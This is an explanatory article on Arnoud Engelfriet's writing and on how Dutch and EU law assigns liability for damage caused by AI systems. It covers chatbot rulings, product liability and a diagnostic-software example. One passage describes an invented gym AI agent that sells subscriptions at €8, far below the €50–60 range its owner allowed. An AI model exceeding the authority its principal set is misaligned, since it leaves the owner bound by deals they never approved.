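# Arnoud Engelfriet on liability for damage caused by AI systems

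## Who is Arnoud Engelfriet, and what does a claim for AI damage rest on?

Arnoud Engelfriet (born 1974) is a Dutch computer scientist and IT lawyer who writes and teaches about the law of software, data and artificial intelligence. He is Chief Knowledge Officer of ICTRecht, a legal services firm in Amsterdam, and the author of Ius Mentis, a website on law and technology. Liability law determines who must compensate a person harmed by an AI system, such as a patient who received a wrong diagnosis. The Netherlands has no separate statute on liability for AI, so victims must rely on the general rules about contracts, wrongful acts and defective products, some of which come from the European Union. Engelfriet's two books on AI deal mainly with the rules that developers and users of AI must follow before anything goes wrong, rather than with liability.

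### From patents to AI compliance

Engelfriet has worked on internet law since 1993. He is qualified as a Dutch and European patent attorney and began his career as intellectual property counsel at Philips. He worked there for ten years according to his profile at the firm ICTRecht (*Arnoud Engelfriet*), and nine according to WordCamp Nederland (2024), a conference where he spoke. At Philips he dealt with software, ICT contracts, joint development agreements, and patent and technology licences.

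Engelfriet moved to ICTRecht in 2008. Steven Ras had founded the firm four years earlier to advise hosting providers and online shops, and much of its early work was on IT contracts and domain name disputes. In *The digital transformation cannot exist without law*, the firm credits Engelfriet's arrival with helping it grow into a full-service consultancy for IT, internet and privacy law. It now has 170 professionals.

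By then he was already blogging about IT law, which he has done every working day since 2007. According to Ius Mentis' *Technology and law*, his website aims to explain law to technologists and technology to lawyers, because the two groups "often seem to speak a different language". The site covers patents, copyright, information security, software and e-commerce, often through crash courses. The Next Web's *Arnoud Engelfriet* lists him as co-founder of the JuriBlox legal suite and maker of NDA Lynn, an AI system that reads confidentiality agreements.

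He leads the Academy, ICTRecht's training arm. There he started the CAICO course for AI compliance officers, who help organisations build or adopt AI within the rules, and he is its principal lecturer. In an interview for TechTarget's *What business leaders should know about EU AI Act compliance*, he described a classroom of people from data, privacy and risk departments who want to move into AI compliance, which he called "more than data protection". He also lectures part-time at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam.

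### What his books cover

The first edition of *AI and Algorithms* (Engelfriet, 2024) appeared in January 2024. After two chapters on the AI landscape and the EU AI Act, it works through the themes of the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI: human oversight, robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, effects on society and accountability. None of the ten chapters is about liability. The closest is chapter 9, "Accountability and Redress in AI Systems", which has sections on accountability mechanisms and on what auditability and redress mean for AI. In the EU guidelines, "redress" means that people whom a system has treated unjustly should have an accessible way to get that put right. This is an ethical demand on organisations and doesn't give anyone a right to sue for damages.

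Engelfriet revised the book in 2025 with Machiel Takens. The bookseller Wristers focuses its description of the new edition on practical compliance: flowcharts for classifying risk, quality-management checklists, plans for monitoring a system after its release, and advice on setting up ethics boards.

*The Annotated AI Act*, first published in 2024, is a reference work for lawyers. The 2025/2026 edition comments on all 113 articles of the Act in 450 pages, with 168 references to the literature, and connects them to the EU's other product rules. Such a commentary follows the order of the statute, and the AI Act has no article on compensation for victims.

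In *Kun je AI vertrouwen voor juridisch werk?* ("Can you trust AI for legal work?"), Engelfriet and five ICTRecht colleagues examined the quality and usefulness of legal advice from language models (Caspers, Engelfriet and colleagues, 2025). Professional liability is one of eight fields the study lists, alongside employment law, contracts and privacy, but the study assesses how well a model advises on law, not who pays when the advice is bad.

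Engelfriet's most direct remark about responsibility comes from the TechTarget interview. Explaining the phrase "trustworthy AI", he said that nobody can really trust a machine, only "the designers and the operators". He did not say how liability is divided between the two, and the interview contains nothing on damages.

### The argument over human words for AI

In a LinkedIn post of 27 June 2025, Engelfriet asked people to stop describing computers in human terms, which he said was bad for legal debate. He wrote that AI does not "learn", "understand" or "think" and called it "Excel on steroids". In his view, writers compare AI to a child learning to read because that sounds more attractive than a spreadsheet, and the comparison then becomes the starting point for a legal position. He wanted lawyers to start from what the system really does.

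Michiel Smit, a doctoral researcher in intellectual property law at Leiden University, answered him in an article on copyright, *De verboden metafoor* ("The forbidden metaphor"). Smit suspects that the post was aimed at a recent ruling from Northern California. The judge had held that training an AI model was fair use, an American exception to copyright, and had compared the training to how a child learns.

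Smit grants that a metaphor is a poor foundation for legal analysis and that the terms of the statute decide the case. But he does not accept that lawyers can avoid human terms altogether. People train too, so "training" is hardly safer than "learning", and "generating" means the same as "creating". A Dutch dictionary defines "automatic" as working without human intervention, which leads back to "autonomous". He also does not think such terms should be banned, because comparing models with people can teach us something. What people write also depends on what they read and heard when young, and the comparison shows how much more data a model needs.

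He also specifies where the comparison fails. A model can store a copyrighted work so that anyone with the right prompt can extract it, whereas nobody can extract works in bulk from a human memory. When Smit typed only the name Hergé into Sora, OpenAI's video generator, it produced pictures of Tintin.

Smit also points out that "Excel on steroids" is itself a metaphor, and an inaccurate one for generative AI, because a generative model needs training on human works, runs on a neural network and produces output that depends partly on chance. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but it weakens Engelfriet's underlying advice less, since Smit agrees that a good understanding of the technology helps the analysis and praises Engelfriet's contributions to that understanding. Both men were writing about copyright, and neither position implies a view on who should pay for damage.

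### Three routes to compensation

A court can order only a person or an organisation to pay, not an AI system, so a victim must first find a defendant. The Dutch law firm Law & More, in its guide *AI liability in the Netherlands*, points victims to the ordinary rules of civil law. Van Kolfschooten and Wijne (2024), in *Diagnosticeren met AI en de aansprakelijkheid van hulpverleners*, similarly found from two cases of medical diagnosis with AI that recovering compensation does not differ fundamentally from recovering it for damage caused by ordinary technology.

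Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system from a software company. The system misses a tumour, the doctor relies on the result, and the patient's treatment starts months late. Dutch law offers three ways to claim compensation.

**Breach of contract** is a claim between the parties to an agreement. The patient can sue the hospital that agreed to treat her, and the hospital can sue the company that sold it the system. Under Article 6:74 of the Dutch Civil Code, the claimant must show that the other party failed to meet its obligations under the contract and that this caused the damage. The claim fails if the other party is not legally responsible for that failure.

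A **tort** is a wrong that obliges a person to compensate someone, even if the two have no contract. The patient could bring a tort claim against the software company, with which she never dealt, and a pedestrian could bring one against the operator of a delivery robot. The claimant must show that the defendant acted wrongly, for instance by taking too little care, that the defendant is responsible for the wrong, and that it caused the damage (Article 6:162). Lawyers call this fault-based liability.

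**Strict product liability** allows an injured person to sue the manufacturer of a defective product, meaning one that lacks the safety people may expect of it. She must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only people, not companies, can bring this claim, so the hospital could not use it to recover its own lost income.

The new EU Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product. According to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025), member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products put on the market from that date. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

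An organisation can face different kinds of claim depending on what it did with the AI. Letselschade Magazine (2025), a Dutch periodical on personal injury, treats a care provider that buys AI as a user. A provider that develops its own AI, or has it developed, may also come under the product liability rules, which gives its patients a stronger claim. If a provider sells AI to others, the usual rules on sale apply.

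### Why the AI Act does not pay victims

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses its own categories for the parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority for non-private purposes, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is not a deployer. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The hospital would be both if it built the system under its own name and then used it.

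These labels help a victim work out whom to sue, but they do not settle who is liable. The law firm Freshfields notes that a provider will typically count as the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, which exposes it to strict liability. A deployer that merely uses the system is not a manufacturer, so a claim against the deployer has to rely on contract or tort.

The Act regulates conduct. The provider of a high-risk system must, among other things, manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system performs. Authorities can fine those who break the rules, up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. The fines go to public funds. A patient who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to the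 supervisory authority, but she cannot base a claim for damages on the Act alone. The GDPR, the EU's privacy regulation, by contrast provides for both fines and a right to compensation.

The gap was deliberate. *AI liability in the EU*, a commentary by the law firm Timelex, explains that the European Commission chose to deal with AI liability through product liability law.

A breach of the Act can still help a victim who sues by one of the other routes. Engelfriet's firm, ICTRecht, writes in *Liability under the AI Act in healthcare* that liability for harm is "readily established" when a product fails to meet statutory requirements, such as those in the AI Act. The patient would still need to show that the breach caused her injury. If the software company kept poor records but the tumour was invisible on the scan, an authority could fine the company, but the patient would have no claim against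 it for the missed diagnosis.

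## When does the business that uses an AI system have to pay?

A business that uses an AI system has to pay for damage mainly when it used the system carelessly or when an error by the system made it break an agreement. A customer with a contract usually has a stronger claim than someone without one, because she does not always have to show carelessness. Engelfriet has taken a position on one kind of user, the professional who passes on bad advice from a language model. For other users, the answer comes mainly from the Dutch Civil Code and partly from two foreign rulings on chatbots.

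### Careless use

If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and she sues the operating company in tort under Article 6:162, she must first show that the company acted wrongfully.

An act is wrongful if it infringes someone's right, breaks a statutory duty or falls short of the care that people owe each other under unwritten law. For accidents, courts usually look at the standard of care. In the leading case, from 1965, a Coca-Cola delivery man had left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café, and a visitor on his way to the toilet fell in. The Dutch Supreme Court considered how likely visitors were not to watch out, how likely this was to lead to an accident, how serious the injuries could be and how much trouble precautions would have taken. The same factors apply to a robot. The pedestrian has a strong case if the company knew that its robot braked late on wet pavements and could easily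 have kept it indoors when it rained. Her case is weak if the robot had run well for years and failed for a reason that nobody at the company could have discovered.

The AI Act matters here because breaking a statutory duty is also wrongful. The deployer of a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, must follow the instructions, monitor the system, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs. Once those duties apply, an employer that lets such software reject applicants without supervision breaks the Act, and in principle also acts wrongfully towards the applicants. Article 6:163 adds the condition that the duty must be meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. An applicant whom the software rejected because of her origin can probably meet this condition, since the Act aims to protect fundamental rights, but a rival employer that lost a good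 candidate probably can't.

The wrongful act must also be attributable to the business, either because the business was at fault or because it must answer for the cause by law or by generally accepted standards. A company will rarely avoid liability by showing that it didn't understand the system it had bought, because it is normally responsible for its own lack of expertise.

Causation is often harder to prove. The rejected applicant must show that proper oversight would have made a difference. If she had a one in five chance of the job, a Dutch court can award her a fifth of the loss, but she still needs evidence for that. The employer holds the logs, and they may not show why the software ranked her low. Van Kolfschooten and Wijne note that the European Commission proposed rules to protect victims because of this opacity.

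There is one exception to the need for fault, which applies to physical machines. Under Articles 6:173 and 6:181 of the Civil Code, a business that uses a defective object that poses a special danger is liable even if it was careful. If the defect already existed when the manufacturer sold the object, the injured person generally has to claim compensation from the manufacturer instead. The Code defines objects as tangible things, so the rule doesn't cover chatbots.

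### Broken agreements

When a customer sues under Article 6:74, it matters more whether the business delivered what it had agreed to deliver than how it did the work. A software developer who promised a working payment module and delivered a broken one has failed to perform, whether he wrote the code himself or had an AI write it.

Many professionals promise only careful effort, though, not a result. A doctor, for example, doesn't guarantee a cure. If she had good reason to trust a well-maintained AI system and it misled her, it is hard to say that she fell short. Jan van Staalduinen, a doctoral researcher in private law at Leiden University, accepts that nobody can call her careless, but argues that she could still be liable under Article 6:74, even if she also consulted other sources of information.

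Whether she has to pay also depends on Articles 6:75 and 6:77. Article 6:75 excuses a party if the failure was not its fault and the law, the contract or generally accepted standards do not make it responsible. Article 6:77 greatly narrows that excuse by making a party that uses an unsuitable object to perform a contract answerable for the resulting failure, unless that would be unreasonable in the circumstances. Law & More include this rule among the grounds on which an AI user may have to pay.

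It is uncertain how far Article 6:77 covers AI systems. Software is not a tangible object, so a court would have to apply the article by analogy or reach the same result through the "generally accepted standards" of Article 6:75. It is also unclear when an AI system is unsuitable. A system that performs exactly as documented will still make some mistakes, so a single mistake does not prove that it was unsuitable for the task.

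The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in two cases about medical implants in June 2020. It held that a care provider does not fail in its obligations merely because an eye implant that met the medical standards of its time later turns out to be unsuitable. In the other case, about breast implants in which the French company PIP had fraudulently used industrial silicone, the court let stand a ruling that the care provider was not liable for the failure. A hospital with a sound, properly tested AI system could use both decisions in its defence. They would help much less if the supplier had already warned of the error.

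A patient doesn't have to find out who in the hospital made the mistake. Letselschade Magazine's *AI in de zorg* (2025) cites Article 7:462, which makes the hospital liable for errors made there even if the patient's contract is with an independent specialist. The individual practitioner can also face disciplinary proceedings, for instance for failing to check a report written by speech recognition software.

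### Can the business blame the system?

When an AI system acts on its own, the business using it might argue that the act was not the business's, that the business could not have foreseen the error, or that it was entitled to trust its supplier.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot suggested that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but staff later told Moffatt that they could not. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the website and a customer has no reason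 to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards this as an incremental step because earlier law already held people liable for automated tools they had programmed in advance. A Canadian small claims tribunal doesn't bind Dutch courts, but a higher court in Germany has since reached a similar result. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for misleading commercial statements that its website chatbot made to consumers and, like the Canadian tribunal, refused to treat the chatbot as a third party.

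The argument should fail in the Netherlands as well. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be the party that broke the contract or committed the tort. The European Parliament suggested an "electronic person" status for advanced robots in 2017, but in 2020 it took the position that AI systems have no legal personality. A Dutch consumer in Moffatt's position could also invoke the rules on misleading commercial practices. Under Article 6:193j, the trader is liable unless it proves that the misleading practice was not its fault and is not attributable to it on any other ground.

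In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority and consumer authority jointly warned that customer service chatbots often give poor or inaccurate answers. Businesses remain fully responsible for those answers, according to bz.nl's *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots* (2025), a law firm's report on the warning. ICTRecht's *Responsible use of AI chatbot for customer service* mentions wrong opening hours and return policies as examples of inaccurate answers.

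Unforeseeability is a better defence, at least against a tort claim, because the standard of care depends on what the business could have known. The defence becomes weaker with every incident. A company that receives complaints about its chatbot and leaves it online can't claim that the next wrong answer was unforeseeable. Showing that the exact error was unpredictable isn't enough either. Everyone who uses a language model knows that it sometimes invents facts, so a court can ask what the business did about that general risk.

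A business can use its trust in the supplier as a defence only if it chose a suitable system, followed the instructions and checked the output where mistakes would have serious consequences. Against a customer with a contract, Article 6:77 applies, and the defence succeeds only if it would be unreasonable to hold the business liable for its tool's failure. If the defence fails, the business may still have a claim against the supplier.

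### The gym and its 2,000 subscriptions

When an AI agent concludes contracts, the first question is whether there is a contract at all. ICTRecht's *Is an agreement with an AI agent legally binding* uses the invented example of a small gym that lets an AI agent negotiate with suppliers, publish offers and sign up customers. The gym goes viral, and the owner discovers that the agent has been selling unlimited access, protein shakes, group classes, physiotherapy and nutrition advice together for €8 a month. Two thousand people have signed up and paid, far more than the gym can hold.

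Under Dutch law a contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and each party's declaration must match its intention (Articles 6:217 and 3:33). An owner who allows the agent to charge between €50 and €60 intends every price in that range, even if he never sees the individual deals. He did not intend a price of €8, which could result from something the agent learned, a wrong setting, a software bug or a hacker.

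The gym could still be bound, because Article 3:35 protects a customer who could reasonably believe that the offer reflected what the gym wanted. ICTRecht compares the case with a ruling on the mail-order company Otto, which had advertised LCD televisions at a mistaken price. The court of appeal found no binding sale, because a reasonably informed buyer would have suspected an error. A price of €8 is so far below the market that customers should have asked questions, and ICTRecht concludes that they in principle cannot rely on it. The gym would then have to refund the payments, but would not have to provide the subscriptions.

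ICTRecht accept that a contract may exist after all if a customer did question the offer. Suppose she typed that it looked too good to be true, and the agent assured her that it was real. She has then investigated the offer by asking the only representative that the gym made available to her. The 2,000 customers may therefore not all be in the same position, and who has a subscription could depend on the chat logs.

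ICTRecht also give weight to the cause of the error. They think a gym that set the wrong parameters or had no controls is less likely to escape the consequences than one that fell victim to an unforeseeable hack. But the cause is more relevant to whether the gym should bear the consequences of a statement it never meant to make than to what the customers could believe. Customers see only the price and the conversation, which look the same whether a hacker or the owner caused the mistake.

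If the contracts bind the gym, it would lose €84,000 in revenue every month compared with charging the lowest permitted price of €50. It would also breach its contract with every member it had to turn away, and it could hardly deny responsibility, because its own agent made the sale. ICTRecht advises strict price limits and human review before confirmations go out, but concedes that such review is burdensome at scale. A block on prices below €50 would have prevented the whole problem.

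### The professional who relied on AI

Engelfriet's own contribution concerns lawyers. For their February 2025 study, Caspers and colleagues put 75 legal questions, covering five fields and three levels of difficulty, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. They asked the free versions each question twice in December 2024 and the paid versions once in January 2025. They used the ordinary chat window and simple prompts, without follow-up questions, to imitate a busy lawyer.

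Experienced lawyers graded the answers for accuracy, relevance and depth of analysis. For accuracy, an answer gained a point for each correct fact or reference that the question called for and lost a point for each wrong one. The table shows the average accuracy out of ten for the paid versions, with the free versions in brackets.

| Field | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
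| Privacy | 8.1 (6.4) | 9.3 (6.4) | 8.7 (4.4) | 6.8 (6.5) |
| Contracts | 7.1 (4.2) | 6.6 (5.0) | 4.8 (4.6) | 7.3 (4.3) |
| Intellectual property | 8.0 (5.4) | 8.2 (7.7) | 8.1 (4.7) | 7.2 (5.1) |
| Employment | 7.6 (6.1) | 6.5 (5.3) | 3.5 (3.4) | 7.0 (4.4) |
| Company law | 8.2 (5.6) | 8.8 (6.9) | 5.9 (5.3) | 6.1 (5.8) |

The team named Claude the winner, but it nearly tied with ChatGPT, averaging 7.9 across the five fields against 7.8. Scores differed more between fields. The systems did better in privacy and intellectual property, where much of the law is European, than in employment law. The team suspects the models had more text to learn from in the European fields. Even the paid versions sometimes invented case law. They also confused basic concepts, such as ending a contract because the other side failed to perform and annulling it as if it had never existed.

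Engelfriet said in *AI faalt op basiskennis*, ICTRecht's press release about the study, that many lawyers expect AI to be good at straightforward factual answers, but that it makes many subtle errors on basic questions. The scores support him only in part. In privacy law, the free versions did far better on easy questions than on hard ones. For intellectual property, the study also acknowledges that harder questions leave more room for general explanation, which earned points under its scoring. Much stronger models have since replaced all those in the test, so the scores reflect how AI performed in early 2025, not what a lawyer can expect today.

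The study's conclusion about liability is less outdated because it does not depend on the error rate. Caspers and colleagues write that "the AI said it" is no defence to a professional error. They think AI increases a lawyer's duty of care because its output sounds convincing but may be wrong. They compare a lawyer who doesn't check the output to one who relies blindly on an intern's work, and add that unchecked or undocumented use could itself count as extra careless.

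They had no Dutch judgment to rely on, so they drew on a New York case in which a lawyer had cited rulings that ChatGPT had made up. They argued that the American judge's reasoning fits Dutch law. That seems right, because Dutch courts ask what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same circumstances, and such a colleague checks that a ruling exists before citing it. It is harder to say how much checking is enough when the source exists but the analysis is subtly wrong. They leave open whether lawyers should treat AI as a research tool, an assistant or an outside adviser, and note that each comparison brings different duties.

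They go further on free chatbots and would almost call it a professional error to use one for real client files, because the answers are poor and the provider has far-reaching access to the data. Elsewhere in the study they write that good verification can produce usable results even with free tools, which weakens the objection about poor answers. Confidentiality is therefore the stronger argument, because checking the answers afterwards cannot undo the disclosure of a client's secrets.

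### Recovering the loss from the supplier

A business that has paid a victim will want to recover the money from the company that supplied the AI. Whether it can do so depends largely on its contract with that company. Drimble's *Kwart bedrijven heeft niets vastgelegd over wie betaalt* (2026) reports that 24 percent of companies have recorded nothing about who is liable when autonomous AI goes wrong.

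The business has the best chance of a successful claim against the supplier if the supplier gave a warranty, for example that the system recognises at least 95 percent of faulty invoices. It can then measure the system against that promise. Without a warranty, it has to argue about what it could reasonably expect from software that everyone knows to be fallible. Under Article 6:89, it must also complain promptly after discovering the problem, or it loses its claim.

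Most suppliers cap their liability. Suppose a logistics company owes a customer €200,000 because its AI planning system sent chilled food to the wrong warehouse. If the software contract limits damages to the annual fee of €30,000, the logistics company has to pay the other €170,000, even if the software alone caused the mistake.

Dutch law gives companies broad but not unlimited freedom to agree on such caps. Under Article 6:248, a supplier cannot rely on a clause if that would be unacceptable by standards of reasonableness and fairness. Courts consider how serious the fault was, how the clause came about and how the parties' positions compared. A cap normally gives no protection if the supplier's management caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence, in the sense of deliberate recklessness. A supplier could therefore lose its cap if it knew of a dangerous flaw and concealed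 it, but not merely because a language model gave an ordinary wrong answer.

Courts can also strike out unreasonably burdensome standard terms, but companies with fifty or more employees cannot invoke that protection. Consumers have stronger protection, because a standard term that excludes or limits a business's liability to them is presumed unreasonable (Article 6:237). Care providers cannot limit their liability to patients at all (Article 7:463). A business may therefore have to compensate its customers in full but recover almost nothing from its supplier.

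An indemnity, a promise to bear another party's loss or the claims made against it, can close part of that gap. Caspers and colleagues compared the four providers' terms as of early 2025. None offered an indemnity with its free or paid consumer version. OpenAI's consumer terms instead required users to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from their use, while Anthropic excluded its liability entirely. All four promised to protect customers of their business versions against copyright claims, but only for unaltered output and only if the customer followed all the terms of use. The protection lapsed if the customer knew or should have known that a prompt would lead to infringement.

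The study recommends using only paid versions because they come with the most safeguards, but that advice is too broad for liability. ChatGPT Plus, one of the paid versions tested, is a consumer subscription and came without an indemnity. An indemnity against copyright claims also would not help a lawyer whose client lost a case because the AI misstated a deadline. The lawyer would need a separate promise from the provider or professional liability insurance to cover that.

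Even a good clause may help little in practice. In *Contractuele aansprakelijkheid voor digitale onveiligheid in B2B relaties*, Nieuwesteeg, Visscher and colleagues found that businesses have a very limited chance of recovering losses from poor digital security. A business has to establish what care its supplier owed, how large the damage was and that the supplier caused it. It may also lack the bargaining power to get better terms or the means to go to court, and the supplier may go bankrupt. The paper is not about AI, but a small company that buys a standard AI service from a large provider faces much the same obstacles and will have even more trouble proving why the system failed.

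## When does the maker have to pay, and what must the victim prove?

The maker of an AI system has to pay when a defect in the system injures someone, damages private property or destroys private data. Under the new Product Liability Directive, the victim must still prove her case, but a court can order the maker to hand over evidence and can presume some facts in her favour.

In an invented case from ICTRecht, Hospital De Linde uses Radio AI, a system that looks for breast cancer on scans. Neither Radio AI nor the professional who checks its result finds a tumour in a patient's scan. Several months later a new scan shows a tumour, and a closer look at the old images reveals a small abnormality. It is now too late for a breast-conserving operation, which might have been possible earlier. To hold the maker of Radio AI, rather than the hospital, liable under the directive, the patient must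 show that the system was defective.

### Old and new products

The Netherlands is putting the directive into its Civil Code through bill 36 906. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked questions about it in April 2026, and the government answered them on 3 September in its *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026). The act has since passed and takes effect on 9 December 2026, the EU deadline, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *More parties liable for defective products*.

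The new rules apply only to products that come onto the market or go into service from that date. If Radio AI has been in use since 2025, the old rules apply. They date from a 1985 directive, which defines a product as a movable thing or electricity. Its drafters did not have software in mind, so the patient would first have to convince the court that Radio AI is a product. This would be easier if the software came built into a scanner, which is clearly a product.

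An older system comes under the new rules if its maker changes it substantially. Suppose the maker retrains Radio AI in 2027 to look for lung cancer as well, and this creates risks the original safety assessment did not cover. The directive treats the changed system as new from that moment. An ordinary bug fix does not have this effect.

### Who counts as the maker?

The directive calls the maker the manufacturer. For an AI system, this will usually be the provider under the AI Act. It makes no difference whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. A company also counts as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on someone else's product or develops a product for its own use.

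De Linde could therefore become a manufacturer itself. ICTRecht warns hospitals that this happens if they use a purchased system under their own brand or substantially modify it. A hospital that only changes a few settings within the supplier's instructions probably does not become a manufacturer.

The manufacturer of a defective component is liable too. If Radio AI runs on an image-recognition model from another company and the fault lies in that model, the patient can sue both companies for the full amount. The companies then have to split the compensation between themselves.

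Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a free image-recognition program and Radio AI's maker builds it into a commercial product that fails, the maker has to pay, not the volunteer. Free software can still be commercial, for instance if users provide personal data in exchange and the company uses it for advertising.

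For products from outside the EU, the victim can turn to the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, she may be able to sue the company that stored, packed and shipped the product. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) explains that a seller who fails to name a liable company within a month of being asked becomes liable itself. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag* (2026), MPs asked whether liability falls on the party with real influence over the product. It does not always, because a shipping company that only handled the product may have to pay and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

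### When is software defective?

Under the directive, a product can be defective because it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers factors such as the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use, who will use it, and whether it meets safety rules, including those on cybersecurity.

A missed tumour does not prove that Radio AI is defective, because no test finds every tumour. If the maker states that the system finds 90 out of 100 tumours, and it does, the patient's tumour may be one of the other ten. She has a better case if the system finds only 60, or if it performs much worse on dense breast tissue and the instructions do not mention this. When a product is meant to prevent harm, as a cancer detector is, the court must also take into account that it failed to do so, but this cannot make every miss a defect.

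Some AI systems keep learning after the sale. The directive expects makers to design such systems so that they do not learn dangerous behaviour. If Radio AI adapts to one hospital's scans and gradually starts to overlook small tumours, its maker cannot avoid liability by blaming what the system learned there.

A maker that still controls its software is also liable for defects that an update introduces and for harm that results from a missing security update. It is not liable if it offered the necessary update and the owner never installed it. A product does not become defective merely because a better version comes out. For example, Radio AI 2 may find more tumours than Radio AI 1 without making the older version unsafe.

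### Is a chatbot's wrong answer a defect?

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, and he ends up in hospital. The chatbot is a product because it is software, but information is not a product. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. She could not use product liability, because the newspaper as a physical object was not defective.

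The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* examines whether the new directive covers AI chatbots, and also discusses social media and similar consumer services. The comparison with a newspaper favours chatbot makers, because in both cases the harm comes from someone following written advice. But the newspaper only printed text that a person had written, whereas a chatbot's main function is to generate answers. Radio AI's result is also information in a sense, and it would be odd to exclude diagnostic software from the directive for that reason.

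The better reading is therefore that a dangerous answer can show that the chatbot is defective. A chatbot that regularly recommends deadly doses lacks the safety people may expect. It is less clear whether a chatbot is defective if it correctly quotes a medical website that is wrong, because the mistake is then in the information. The Court of Justice has not yet decided either question under the new rules.

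Most wrong answers will fall outside the directive anyway because of the kind of damage they cause. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed Jake Moffatt about a discount, but he lost only money, so he would have had no claim against the chatbot's maker under the directive, even if the answer was a defect.

### Which damage counts, and how the maker can defend itself

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used only for work, and drops the old €500 threshold for property damage. It now also covers destroyed or corrupted data, so someone who loses photos to a faulty update can claim the cost of recovering them. If they can restore the photos from a free backup, they have no such cost to claim. The directive doesn't cover data that they also used for work.

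The patient's claim concerns the harm that the delay caused. The maker may owe her compensation for the more invasive operation, additional treatment and lost income. It does not owe her compensation for the cancer itself, because she had it before anyone used Radio AI.

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product came onto the market. This defence fails if the maker still controls the software and the defect was caused by the software itself, an update or the lack of a necessary update.

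The maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that its own engineers missed it isn't enough. This defence looks weak for common AI errors. Developers may not be able to predict which scan a system will misread, but they know that performance can fall when a hospital uses different equipment, and they can test for that.

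The professional's mistake at De Linde does not reduce the compensation the maker owes the patient, although the maker can seek a contribution from the hospital. The patient's own carelessness can reduce it, for instance if she ignored an invitation for a follow-up scan.

The maker cannot use contract terms to exclude or limit its liability to the victim, so a clause disclaiming responsibility for missed tumours has no effect against the patient. A warning that the system is unsuitable for people with breast implants can matter, because it affects what users may expect, but a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

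Victims have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Their right to sue normally ends ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

### How can a patient prove what went wrong?

In an undated column for the legal news site Advocatie, Engelfriet argued that AI draws conclusions from correlations in large amounts of data but often cannot explain why those correlations exist. This makes proof difficult, though he was not writing about compensation. He considers "computer says no" legally unacceptable, even if there is no real explanation to give. He thinks a decision tree or a list of relevant factors can help people find and correct forbidden factors. He also warned that a system may use factors nobody intended, such as treating a claimant's home in Amstelveen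 as a sign that her case is weak.

Engelfriet was writing about bias and robot judges and did not apply the argument to claims for damages, but the patient in ICTRecht's case would face the same problem. For example, Radio AI might have learned to rely on a mark that one brand of scanner leaves on its images. She would have no way of knowing this, and the maker might not know either.

The directive makes her claim easier to prove, but the burden of proof stays with her, so she still loses if the facts remain unclear and no presumption applies. First, she has to make her claim plausible. The old scan with the visible abnormality is a good start, especially if an independent radiologist states that such a system should have flagged it.

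The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, error reports from other hospitals and the record of her scan. The order may not go further than is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The maker can also ask her for relevant evidence, such as her medical file. This disclosure rule applies only between the parties to the case, so if she sues only the maker, she needs to use the ordinary Dutch rules to obtain De Linde's logs.

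The court presumes that Radio AI is defective in any of three situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The patient shows that the system breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The damage resulted from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

The second situation partly confirms ICTRecht's view that breaking statutory requirements readily leads to liability. If the maker ignored a legal duty to test the system's accuracy, the patient does not have to prove separately that it was unsafe. But a missing address on the packaging would not help her. The third situation is of little use for a single missed tumour, because it looks like an ordinary error. It would help if Radio AI had declared every scan healthy for a week.

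Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. For example, late treatment is a typical result of a system that overlooks tumours.

If the patient still faces excessive difficulties after the disclosure, for example because the technology is too complex, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works internally. This is the directive's main answer to the problem that Engelfriet described. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, so judges will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

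All these presumptions are rebuttable, which means the court accepts them until the maker disproves them. Radio AI's maker could show that the system performed as well as promised, or that De Linde used a scanner the instructions excluded. It could also prove that by the first scan the tumour was already too advanced for a breast-conserving operation.

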